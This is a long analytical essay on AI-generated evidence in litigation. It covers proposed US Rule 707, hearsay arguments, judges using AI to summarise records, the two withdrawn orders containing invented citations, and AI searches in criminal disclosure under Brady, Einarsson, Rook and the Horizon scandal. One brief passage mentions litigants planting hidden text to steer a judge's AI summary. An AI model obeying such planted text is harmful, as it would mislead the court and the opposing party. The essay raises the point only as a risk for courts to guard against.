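The draft borrows its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which describes a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A language model that labels emails probably fits, if a label counts as a prediction or decision, but a spreadsheet that counts the emails for each month probably doesn't. Many ordinary tools are harder to classify because, as the Justice Department told the committee, they combine AI with other technology. For example, if some of the emails were scans, text-recognition software that uses machine learning might have extracted their text.

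The new definition doesn't solve the problem with the 900 labels, because the revised rule still applies only to evidence that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness gave it. If a judge did apply it, the committee's draft note suggests what to examine:

| Question in the draft note | What it would mean for the chart |
|---|---|
| Were the inputs sufficient? | Whether the 40,000 emails are a fair set, and what the pump maker's own review missed |
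| Has someone validated the process in similar circumstances? | The paralegal's two checks of these emails, more than a vendor's test on another case |
| What records does the system keep, and can anyone reproduce the output? | The instruction, the model version and the label for each email |
| Have independent evaluators tested it, and can the other side get access? | Published tests of the tool, and whether the pump maker can run it |
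| Does the other side know enough about how it works? | The prompts and a list of the 900 emails |

Under the note, a judge should usually find a method unreliable if nobody can explain the system, but an expert can overcome this by explaining how it was trained and using validation studies to show a low error rate. This approach suits language models because their errors can be measured even though nobody can trace exactly why the model labelled a particular email. The paralegal checked the model's work, found that about 10% of the emails it marked were marked wrongly, and estimated how many it had missed.

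For a chart like this, the presumption in favour of an expert may lead a party to call the wrong witness. A computer scientist could explain how language models work without knowing whether these labels are right. Someone who has read the 900 emails and a random sample of the rest, perhaps with a statistician's help on the sample, can answer that question better. The judge could accept such proof under the revised draft, but only as an exception.

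The notice requirement would help the pump maker less than it seems, because the civil rules already require parties to list their exhibits, including summaries, usually at least 30 days before trial. The pump maker still needs the list of emails behind each bar in the chart. Roth suggested a good-cause exception to the notice requirement, since a party may not realise before trial that it will need an expert.

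The expert might appear only at the pretrial hearing, while the paralegal presents the chart to the jury. The draft note acknowledges that the other side can't cross-examine a machine, and suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it. The other side could also present its own data or show that the system had given inconsistent answers. In the pump case, the other side's lawyers could run the same instruction again and show the jury which emails received different labels.

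### Where the proposal stands

The committee planned to hear from AI specialists and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting, set for 15 October in Boston according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* said the October symposium was meant to decide whether Rule 707 and a companion draft on deepfakes were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

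A search found no public record of what the symposium or the meeting decided. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. The committee that oversees the drafting of all the federal rules next meets on 5 January 2027.

Even if the project survives, no version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years, according to a May estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Ontario may move faster. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules and expected to have the text ready in November.

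### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, an American law professor, proposes treating AI statements as hearsay. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. The current rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so judges would have to read that definition broadly or the rules committee would have to change it.

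Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This reasoning can equally support Bellin's position. Courts normally exclude a statement when the person who made it can't be questioned, so the impossibility of questioning a machine could be a reason for caution rather than for an exemption. Lawyers can ask a language model why it labelled an email, but its answer may be a plausible explanation made up afterwards.

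If a judge treated the model's labels as hearsay, the paralegal could not simply present the chart. The exception for business records would not help, because the lawyers made the chart for the lawsuit, not in the ordinary course of business. The residual exception requires strong signs that a statement is trustworthy, and the statement must also be more probative than any other evidence the lawyers could reasonably obtain. Here they could get better evidence by having someone check the emails. An expert could still rely on the labels under Rule 703 if other experts in the field reasonably would, though the judge would normally limit what the expert could tell the jury about them.

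For this chart, the hearsay approach works better than either version of Rule 707. The judge would not have to decide whether counting emails requires expertise, and the 900 labels would stay out of evidence until someone had checked them. Once the paralegal had read the emails, she could present the 810 whose labels she agreed with under Rule 1006, because the jury would then be relying on her reading rather than the model's.

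The approach is harder to apply to AI output found in discovery. Suppose the pump maker's files contain meeting notes written by an AI assistant, which record that the manager agreed to leave the seals out of the customer notice. The notes are both a found document and an AI's analysis of a conversation. Rule 707 would probably not cover them, because taking notes requires no expertise. If they were hearsay, the factory owner could argue that the company had adopted them, for example by circulating them without correction, or that it kept such notes as a regular business practice. The lawyers would then at least have to find out whether anyone at the meeting had read the notes. If the hearsay rule didn't apply, the judge could admit the notes once someone had authenticated them, even if the assistant had confused the manager with the engineer.

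## When judges use AI to read the record

The judge can have an AI tool summarise the emails in chambers without asking permission, although the factory owner's lawyers need the judge's permission to show the jury an AI-made chart of the same emails. The rules of evidence don't apply to the summary because nobody is offering it as proof, and the parties may never learn that it exists.

Suppose the pump maker asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the grounds that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The two sides file 3,000 pages of depositions, emails and test reports. *Judging AI*, an article by an American judge, cites a common estimate that an experienced lawyer or paralegal takes an hour to summarise about 25 pages of deposition testimony. At that rate, summarising the file would take 120 hours, while an AI tool could produce a draft in minutes.

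### What judges and their staff use AI for

Federal judges are trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

A review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, cited in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), found that courts already used AI for both judicial and administrative tasks. According to TechYes, the two researchers consider organising a timeline or searching exhibits lower-risk, and translation, legal analysis and predicting the outcome higher-risk. Timelines seem to belong in the higher-risk group. A timeline that omits the pump maker's halt in shipments to hot regions could change a judge's view of the case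 as much as a bad legal analysis could, and the judge would have less reason to question it.

The best figures on how many judges use AI come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. They emailed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common task (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents, such as by searching or asking questions about them (15.5%). The figure for document review rises to 31.8% if it includes summaries, timelines and other analysis of documents. Two judges said they used AI to make decisions, and five said they used it to inform decisions.

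These numbers are rough. Because only 110 judges answered that question, the true share of judges who review documents with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%, even if those who replied were typical. Fifteen judges named AI tools they used and then said they didn't use AI in their work. Several didn't know what their staff were doing, so Jaitley and colleagues think judges probably under-report use by their clerks. A fifth of the judges formally banned AI in chambers, a third allowed it, and about a quarter had no official policy.

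### The two withdrawn orders

The ABA Journal reports that two federal judges withdrew orders in 2025 after litigants pointed out errors in them. According to Above the Law, both judges at first blamed clerical error. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them to explain. In October they told him that their staff had used AI.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research in a securities case. The resulting order contained invented quotations from court decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). Neals already prohibited this use of AI, but he had told his staff only orally. Fox News reports that he has since put the ban in writing.

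The other order bears more directly on reading a record. A law clerk to Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, used the AI search tool Perplexity to gather information from the public docket and help draft the order. It referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case. Wingate told Grassley that somebody had put an early draft on the docket before the usual review by several lawyers.

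Wingate now requires an independent second review and printed copies of every cited case, according to Particle News. Checking the printouts should reveal any invented precedents, but to catch an invented allegation, the second reviewer has to compare the draft's statements of fact with what the parties filed.

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley dismissed the judges' explanations because a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. He is right that the judges must answer for the orders, but their explanations help show how to prevent a repeat. Both chambers issued drafts before the normal checks were done, and the mistakes were so glaring that the litigants saw them at once. If a summary had left out an important email, the omission would have been much harder to notice.

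### VP Evans and the lack of appeals

Judge Christopher McNall of England's First-tier Tribunal used AI more carefully in *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a tax case, and disclosed its use in the decision. He used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary provides to its members, to summarise the papers in an application for disclosure of documents. He treated the summaries as first drafts, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use the tool for legal research. He thought the application suited this approach because he was deciding it on written submissions, with no witnesses and nobody's honesty in question.

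The parties in *VP Evans* could compare the decision with their own short submissions and appeal if it had missed something. The pump maker's summary judgment motion would be a much harder test, because it depends on 3,000 pages of evidence and on what the manager knew.

A search found no appeal in 2026 that challenged a judge's AI-assisted reading of the evidence. The nearest case is from Argentina, where a court reportedly annulled a criminal conviction in 2025 because the judge had allegedly drafted the ruling with ChatGPT without disclosing it. A phrase left in the text revealed the use of ChatGPT, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The lack of appeals is weak evidence that judges' AI summaries are accurate, because parties can't challenge a summary they don't know exists.

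### Experiments on judges

In the largest experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first group, with 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and training in how to use it. The second received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

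Districts where more judges had received the chatbot and its training resolved more cases. A district with the median share of such judges, about 20%, resolved roughly 1,848 more cases a year than a district with none, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. A language model that compared opinions from before and after rated the later one better 59% of the time for the trained judges and 42% for the control group. It agreed with two Pakistani lawyers about as often as they agreed with each other.

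The chat logs are less reassuring, because about a fifth of the prompts asked the model to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little input from the judge. The trained judges sent an average of about 212 prompts each, so a fifth would be roughly 40 per judge.

The stable appeal rate is only weak evidence that quality didn't fall. Mehmood and colleagues built JudgeGPT, the tool they tested, and had one year of court records after its introduction. It will take several years to see how often higher courts reverse the decisions. The appeal rate also doesn't capture errors that litigants can't see. JudgeGPT searched past rulings and statutes, not the evidence in the judge's current case, so the trial didn't measure whether its summaries of evidence were accurate.

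Older research looks at risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. That may not hold for summaries, because a judge who reads a summary instead of the file has little basis for disagreeing with it, while a risk score can still be checked against the file.

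*Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model on cases that real judges had decided in earlier experiments, using the materials from those experiments. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges had, and its results were much like those of a group of students. This suggests that a judge who asks a model how a case should come out will tend to get a rule-bound answer. The study doesn't show that the model can work out what happened from conflicting evidence, because the researchers gave it a prepared case file.

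None of these studies compares judges who read an AI summary with judges who read the evidence. In a direct test, every judge would get a summary of the same mock file and could open the full file. For a random half of the judges, the summary would omit the document most damaging to the pump maker. If those judges ruled for the pump maker more often, access to the documents would not be enough to protect the factory owner.

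### Facts that neither side has seen

A judge might ask a chatbot whether rubber seals normally soften at 80 degrees. The answer could come from the model's training data or from a web page that neither side has read, so neither side's expert could correct it. Some judges in the American survey said they used AI for factual research, though one used it only to find authoritative sources.

The usual safeguard is to restrict the tool to the filed record and let the parties respond to any outside fact. The American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct bars judges from investigating the facts themselves, online or elsewhere. But a tool given only the record still interprets it using what it learned in training. If it adds a sentence about how rubber behaves, the judge may assume the sentence came from an expert's report and so not disclose it to the parties as an outside fact.

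This concern doesn't mean judges must disclose every AI summary. Law clerks have always written private memos about the record, and a faithful summary adds nothing to the evidence.

### A missing document

Suppose the summary of the 3,000 pages omits the manager's reply, "Agreed, leave it out of the customer notice." Even if the rest of the summary is accurate, the judge may conclude that no jury could find concealment. As with the lawyers' chronologies, checking the summary's citations won't reveal the omission.

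Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges in England "must always read the underlying documents". If they do, an omission from an AI summary does little harm. But reading 3,000 pages at a minute each takes 50 hours, and a judge who has spent that time needs the summary much less. The guidance also lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI, which will tempt busy judges to read only the passages the summary cites. Nobody outside the judge's chambers can tell whether a judge has done this.

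A more practical safeguard would let each side name perhaps 20 documents for the judge to read in full, whatever the summary contains. The factory owner would list the manager's reply. The safeguard would work less well for people without lawyers, who may not know which documents matter. The judge could also send both sides the summary and ask what is missing, but that would give the lawyers something new to argue about and might reveal what the judge was thinking.

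A party could also try to influence the summary with hidden text. The English guidance warns judges about this, and a litigant has already tried it in Connecticut.

### Reasons that aren't the judge's own

The losing side is entitled to know why it lost. If a model drafts the reasons and the judge then agrees with them, the published reasons may not describe how anyone weighed the evidence. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, makes this more likely.

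Both the English guidance and Grassley rely on holding judges personally responsible for everything issued in their names. That gives judges a good reason to check the work, but a signature can't prove that they did. The intern used AI even though Neals was responsible for the order and had banned AI from the work.

It would help if judges recorded their conclusion and main reasons before asking a model to draft anything. In about a fifth of the prompts from Pakistan, the judge had apparently settled the result before asking the model to write or edit the text. An outsider could confirm whether the judge decided first only from the judge's notes and chat logs. Courts generally keep a judge's deliberations from the parties because judges need to test ideas in private, but a chief judge or court inspector could audit a sample of the logs without showing them to the litigants.

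### Confidential exhibits on outside computers

The pump maker may have filed its design drawings under seal. If a clerk uploads them to a personal chatbot account, they go to a company that has no contract with the court, even though a protective order may forbid the factory owner's lawyers to do the same.

Guidance for English judges requires them to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world, and advises them to use work devices and secure tools. Its warning that such chatbots may use what one person types to answer others is overstated, since answering a question doesn't by itself change the model. The rule is still sensible for judges who don't have time to read each provider's terms.

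Its weaknesses are that it depends on staff following it and that the parties can't see the terms of the court's own tools. In the American survey, 28.6% of judges had used ChatGPT in their work, though they hadn't necessarily uploaded exhibits. Courts could publish a list of approved tools and state how long each provider keeps documents, so that the pump maker could object before filing the drawings.

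### How the rules compare

The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance to the federal courts in July 2025. The guidance allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI but cautions them against delegating decisions to it. They must check what the AI produces, and courts should consider whether to disclose its use. Each court can set its own policy. The office's director, Robert Conrad, also answered Grassley's questions that October.

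England has gone further in telling judges to read the documents, but less far on disclosure. Its guidance imposes no general duty on judges to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so McNall went beyond it in *VP Evans*. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, adds that AI will support but not replace judicial decision-making, with "strict safeguards and robust testing". It is meant mainly for the senior judges and officials who choose and test the tools. In Canada, the national judicial council also updated its guidelines in October, as Salyzyn (2026) notes in *Summarize This?*

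The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Suppliers must manage the risks of such systems, test their accuracy and design them so that people can oversee them. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, fall outside the category. According to Robinson (2026), in *When the agent becomes a witness*, an amending regulation postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

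| | US federal interim guidance | English guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Advice, which each court can develop | Guidance for judges and their staff | Binding law |
| Checking the output | Users must verify it | Judges must check it and read the underlying documents | Trained people must oversee the system |
| Telling the parties | Courts should consider it | No general duty | A right to an explanation of the system's role in some decisions |
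| Start | July 2025 | Current version, October 2025 | High-risk duties, 2 December 2027 |

A tool that summarises exhibits seems to fit the European category, because it helps a judge interpret the facts. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts some systems that perform only a "preparatory task" and don't pose a significant risk to people's rights. A supplier could argue that a summary is preparatory, since the judge decides later. That argument is weak if the judge uses the summary to choose what to read, because an omission from the summary can then determine the result.

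Robinson reports that the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers certain decisions based on the output of high-risk systems, but it isn't clear how useful it will be before the other high-risk rules take effect. From December 2027, courts using these systems will have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. An appeal can easily take longer than that, and the logging rule doesn't entitle the parties to see the logs. A party that suspects a judge relied on a faulty summary should therefore ask the court to preserve the logs as soon as the party receives the decision.

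## Criminal cases and the defence's means to test the search

Suppose prosecutors charge the pump maker's manager with fraud for hiding the seal defect from customers. Investigators have seized the company's servers, so the state now holds the 200,000 documents. The manager has lost his job and access to his work email, and he could go to prison. In a civil case, each side searches its own files for what the other side has requested. Here the prosecutors search the seized files for evidence against the manager, and they must also hand over anything they hold there that helps him.

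### What prosecutors must disclose

In the United States, this duty comes from *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision. In *United States v. Skilling* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit set out what a defendant must show to prove a breach. The prosecution must have suppressed evidence that favoured the defendant, either by pointing to innocence or by damaging a witness's credibility. The evidence must also have been material, meaning it could reasonably undermine confidence in the verdict, but the defendant need not prove that the jury would have acquitted. Finally, the defendant must have looked for the evidence with reasonable diligence.

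In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors to disclose anything that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or assisting the defence. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) explains that investigators must follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. They must also list the relevant material they don't plan to use, and the defence usually receives the list of non-sensitive items.

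The English test is easier to meet, because a document can qualify even if it would probably not have changed the verdict. The list also shows the defence what the police have, which *Brady* does not require. But the list covers only what someone considered relevant. An email that the search did not retrieve may appear only within a bulk entry, or not at all.

### Why a search for guilt can miss favourable evidence

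Suppose investigators train a classifier on emails in which employees discuss softening seals and customer complaints. It finds the engineer's warning, but it would probably give these documents low scores:

- a calendar entry showing that the manager was on leave when he supposedly approved the customer notice
- a message in which the engineer, now the main prosecution witness, tells a friend that he wants the manager fired
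- an order for seals rated to 120 degrees, which the manager placed in April.

A language model told to find "documents showing that the manager hid the defect" could miss all three as well. The investigators could add a second instruction, asking for documents suggesting that he believed the seals were safe or tried to replace them. This would take little effort and might well find the order. It would probably not find the calendar entry, which matters only to someone who knows that the manager denies approving the notice.

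Random sampling is a weak check on this kind of failure because favourable documents can be rare. If 40 of them remain among 190,000 that the tool set aside, a random sample of 2,000 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. Searches designed by someone who knows the defence case are more likely to find them. In England, the defence can guide the prosecutors' search by serving a statement of what it disputes. A defendant who doesn't want to reveal the defence case early needs a way to search the documents independently.

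### Handing over everything

Prosecutors can avoid some of these problems by giving the defence the whole collection. They gave Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, an "open file" of several hundred million pages, but did not point him to a single favourable document. He argued that its size effectively concealed the evidence in his favour, because scores of lawyers working around the clock would have needed years to read the file.

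The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument. Prosecutors generally need not direct a defendant to favourable evidence within a larger mass they have disclosed. But the court also relied on the fact that the file was electronic and searchable, and that the government had supplied indexes, a set of "hot documents" and access to databases from earlier Enron litigation. The court thought the government was in no better position than Skilling to find favourable evidence. The Supreme Court set aside part of the decision in 2010, but on a different issue.

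The size of a disclosure can still contribute to a *Brady* violation. The court gave three examples: padding the file with pointless material, making it unduly hard to use, and hiding favourable evidence that the government knows about. A prosecutor who delivered ten million scanned pages without searchable text would risk making the file unduly hard to use.

AI review weakens the court's assumption that both sides start from the same position. Suppose the prosecutors run a language model over the whole file and it labels 300 documents as helpful to the defence. They have a short list that the defendant lacks, even if nobody has opened it. Under *Skilling*, the government may not hide evidence of which it is "actually aware", but the ruling doesn't settle whether a label nobody has read counts as awareness. The prosecutors could avoid the question by handing over the labels with the documents.

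### Einarsson: the right to ask for a search

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, including adequate time and facilities to prepare a defence. It also requires "equality of arms", meaning the prosecution must not have an unfair procedural advantage. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights applied these principles to a large electronic search. After the Icelandic bank Kaupþing collapsed in 2008, three of its leaders and a major shareholder had been convicted of market manipulation, and some of them also of breach of trust.

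The prosecutor narrowed the seized data with keyword searches in a discovery program called Clearwell. Investigators then searched the results further and read some of them.

| Collection | Size | What the defence received |
|---|---|---|
| Everything seized | About 20 million emails, and other data | The defendants' own emails and recorded calls |
| Documents "tagged" by the first searches | About 776,000, in three folders | Neither access nor a list |
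| Documents the investigators judged relevant | Not stated | Copies or access, and a list |
| Evidence given to the trial court | About 6,300 pages | Copies, or transcripts of recorded interviews |

The defendants wanted access to the first two collections. The court held that prosecutors may sift a vast collection to make it manageable, but that letting the defence help define relevance would in principle be an important safeguard. It did not recognise a right to search everything. The defendants had not named any issue that more searching might clarify, and the court called an unspecified search a "fishing expedition". The court also found that the prosecution had no advantage, because prosecutors didn't know what the unsorted data contained either.

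The tagged documents were different, because the prosecution had reviewed and selected from them without involving the defence or a judge. The court said that the defence should in principle have been able to search them, or have someone search them on its behalf. Refusing such a search would raise an issue under Article 6. This does not amount to a right to use Clearwell, because the prosecution could run the search for the defence. The court found no violation on this point, by six votes to one, mainly because the defendants had never formally asked a judge for access to the full collection or for further searches, and had not said what kind of evidence they wanted.

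Judge Darian Pavli dissented. He compared the demand for detail to asking the defence to say where in a haystack the needle was, and thought a defence search would be no more of a fishing expedition than the prosecution's own. He noted that the defendants had asked for lists of the documents that matched certain keywords, and the Icelandic courts had refused. Citing *Skilling*, he argued that the defence should by default get search abilities comparable to the prosecution's.

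Pavli has the better argument about the unsorted data. The US Supreme Court rejected the "fishing expedition" objection in civil cases in 1947, and it is odd to give that objection more force in a criminal case, where the person asking to search could go to prison. The majority's ruling is still of practical use to defence lawyers, who should ask for specific searches in writing and take any refusal to a judge before the trial.

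### Rook: a copy the defence can read

Seven weeks later, in *Rook v. Germany* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a defendant who had received everything but said it came too late and in the wrong form. Michael Rook, a former managing director of an electronics retailer, was on trial for taking bribes. The police had recorded about 45,000 phone calls and seized about 14 million electronic files, of which they judged around 1,100 relevant.

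Rook's lawyer asked for a copy of the files in April 2012 and received one in May. But the police had loaded the files into a forensic program, and reading the copy required the same program, which cost €4,031.72. The trial court refused to make the state pay, reasoning that Rook could afford the program because he had three lawyers. In July the lawyer asked for a version that free software could open. He received it on 4 September, during the trial, and the verdict came on 21 December.

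The court found no violation, and BayRVR's *Right to disclosure of evidence under modern data circumstances* (2019) notes that the decision was unanimous. The court held that the defence needed an effective opportunity to analyse the collection and pick out the files it considered relevant, but not time to read every file, and that three and a half months was enough. At 100 files an hour, reading all 14 million would have taken one person about 70 years.

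The court accepted that lawyers don't usually have such an expensive program, but it didn't decide who should have paid for it. It held that the defence had enough time, even if counted only from when the readable copy arrived. The lawyer could also have examined the files at the police station from February, but never did so. *Rook* therefore doesn't give defendants a right to the state's search program.

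The case also does not establish a right to a copy of everything, because the German authorities had agreed to provide the files. For the phone calls, the court accepted that the lawyer could listen with a police officer present but could not take copies, because the recordings contained other people's private conversations.

The two judgments are hard to reconcile. *Einarsson* compares data that the prosecution hasn't examined to evidence it never collected, whereas *Rook* states that the duty to disclose covers all potentially relevant material the authorities hold, even if they never considered it. A defendant who wants to search unread files should rely on *Rook*, and should also explain what the search might find, because the court in *Einarsson* expected defendants to do so.

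### Prosecutors' tools and the Fisher review

The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery in England and Wales, announced in 2018 that it had tested AI to pick out privileged material in documents from its Rolls-Royce investigation. A search found no public account of the tools the office uses now. The Home Office says most police forces in England and Wales have AI tools that redact text. The government plans to spend £115 million over three years on AI and automation for the police.

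The barrister Jonathan Fisher reviewed the disclosure rules for the government and made 45 recommendations in March 2025. The government accepted 35 of them in July 2026, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026). These are the ones that matter most for AI searches:

| Fisher's recommendation | The government's answer |
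|---|---|
| State in the official code that nobody has to review every item by hand, and that technology can help to find relevant and disclosable material | Agreed; it will amend the code |
| Write a protocol on AI for all the agencies | Agreed; the protocol will cover human oversight, testing and records |
| Tell the defence which technology the prosecution used and how it checked the quality | Agreed in principle, with details to be settled |
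| Have an officer certify that the tool was set up and operated properly | Prefers assurance across the whole organisation |
| In the most complex cases, hold a hearing to agree what the defence will learn about the software, and whether it can use it | Will explore a pilot |

The first change is sensible, because nobody can read 14 million files. But the government has firmly accepted only the part that reduces prosecutors' work, while the defence's means of checking that work still depend on further consultation and a possible pilot. The technology law body SCL, commenting on the response, expects transparency to be the issue to watch and challenges to become more technical.

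The government's position on certification is also weak, because an organisation can test a tool thoroughly without learning whether the investigators in a particular case left "the blue unit" out of their instructions. In an American civil case, a named lawyer signs for the search. A criminal defendant has more at stake and should have at least the same safeguard.

The government also plans to pilot technology that helps to write the lists of unused material. Prosecutors rely on the descriptions in these lists to decide which documents to inspect. If the software describes the engineer's message about getting the manager fired as "personal correspondence", a prosecutor may never open it. The pilot should test whether the descriptions are accurate and whether they lead prosecutors to documents favourable to the defence.

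### Tools for the defence

The defence can use the same kinds of software on the documents it receives. Its task is easier in one way, because a single document may be enough to create reasonable doubt, whereas a party producing documents must find most of the responsive ones. Even a question-answering tool that misses half the relevant emails could be very useful to the manager's lawyer, who might ask it where the manager was on the day someone approved the notice.

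Cost is a bigger obstacle. At ten cents a document, running a language model over a collection the size of Rook's would cost $1.4 million. Training a classifier would be cheaper, though the lawyer would first have to find some useful examples. Defendants often know who wrote to whom, so the cheapest first step is to narrow the collection by date and person, as the court in *Rook* expected. None of this works if the files arrive in a form the defence can't search. A 2012 US Justice Department protocol, which Pavli cites, recommends giving the defence a searchable file and a table of contents.

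Legal aid in England may not cover enough of this work early on. Fisher asked the government to consider whether funding supports early engagement with disclosure. The Home Office agreed that it should and acknowledged that few lawyers claim the payment available for work before charge.

### Access to the prosecution's system

Defence lawyers argue that reading the results is not enough if only the prosecution can use the system that selected them. The defendants in *Einarsson* described another case from the Icelandic banking crisis, in which prosecutors said that a bank had made a loan without security. According to the defendants, this was a mistake, which came to light only after the defence was allowed to search certain emails.

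Iceland's government replied that the data contained bank customers' financial details and employees' private messages, that only the police had the legal power to investigate, and that new searches would require reloading the data into Clearwell. The European Court of Human Rights thought the privacy problems could be overcome and that further searches would have been technically "rather straightforward".

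Vendors usually object that access would expose trade secrets. American courts have ruled both ways, in cases about forensic software rather than document review. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeal court refused to order disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, because the defendant had not shown enough need. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered access to the same program's code under a protective order. Another New Jersey panel, in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), ordered prosecutors to disclose information about a facial recognition system that had helped identify a robbery suspect, including its error rates.

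The trade-secret objection is much weaker for document review, because the defence rarely needs the source code. A language model's source code would not show why the model rejected the calendar entry. The manager's lawyer would learn more from the kinds of record a civil protocol can require, such as search terms, instructions and the results of any blind sample. Most of these belong to the prosecution rather than the vendor. If the prosecution objects that its instructions reveal its strategy, a judge could inspect them privately and release the parts that define what the tool looked for.

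The defence lawyer also needs to run new searches. An account on the prosecution's review platform would let the lawyer do this without copying the data, and the judge could block access to unrelated private files. Asking the police to run the searches is cheaper, but it shows them what the defence is looking for. In *Rook*, the lawyer had to give the police his search terms before he could hear the calls. A technician outside the prosecution team could run the searches instead and keep the terms confidential.

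### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office prosecutions in Britain show how defendants can be wrongly convicted when they can't examine the system behind the evidence. Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, showed money missing from Post Office branches. The Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and many went to prison. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls.

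English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence otherwise, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A sub-postmaster who suspected a fault therefore had to produce some evidence of it, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the fault records. Requesting parties in American civil cases face a similar problem when they must show a gap in the documents produced before they can learn how the other side searched.

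The law used to be stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, and that it had either been working properly or had a fault that did not affect the output. According to the Law Gazette, Parliament repealed the section in a 1999 Act after the Law Commission concluded that it served "no useful purpose".

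People disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. The Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. Academics from the Probable Futures project say prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable, and that prosecutors should treat the errors of probabilistic tools as evidence that may help the defence.

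The ministry is right that a new burden of proof would not have been enough. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence about Horizon at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster, and the jury still wrongly convicted her. But the two reforms work best together, because a duty to prove reliability would give the defence a reason to demand the fault records in every case and give a judge a reason to exclude the evidence if the records didn't arrive.

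Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. On 11 February 2026, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. She withdrew the amendment that day but said she would seek a change at the bill's next stage. The presumption was still in force at the time of the debate.

The presumption, like proposed Rule 707 in the United States, matters mainly when prosecutors rely on the software's own output, for example by telling the jury that a search found no message in which the manager warned a customer.

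The old section 69 would be a poor test of such a search. A classifier can work as its makers intended and still miss a third of the relevant documents, so a witness could truthfully say that it was "operating properly". For AI tools, a revived section would need to call for the measured error rate on documents like those in the case and any faults the maker knows about.
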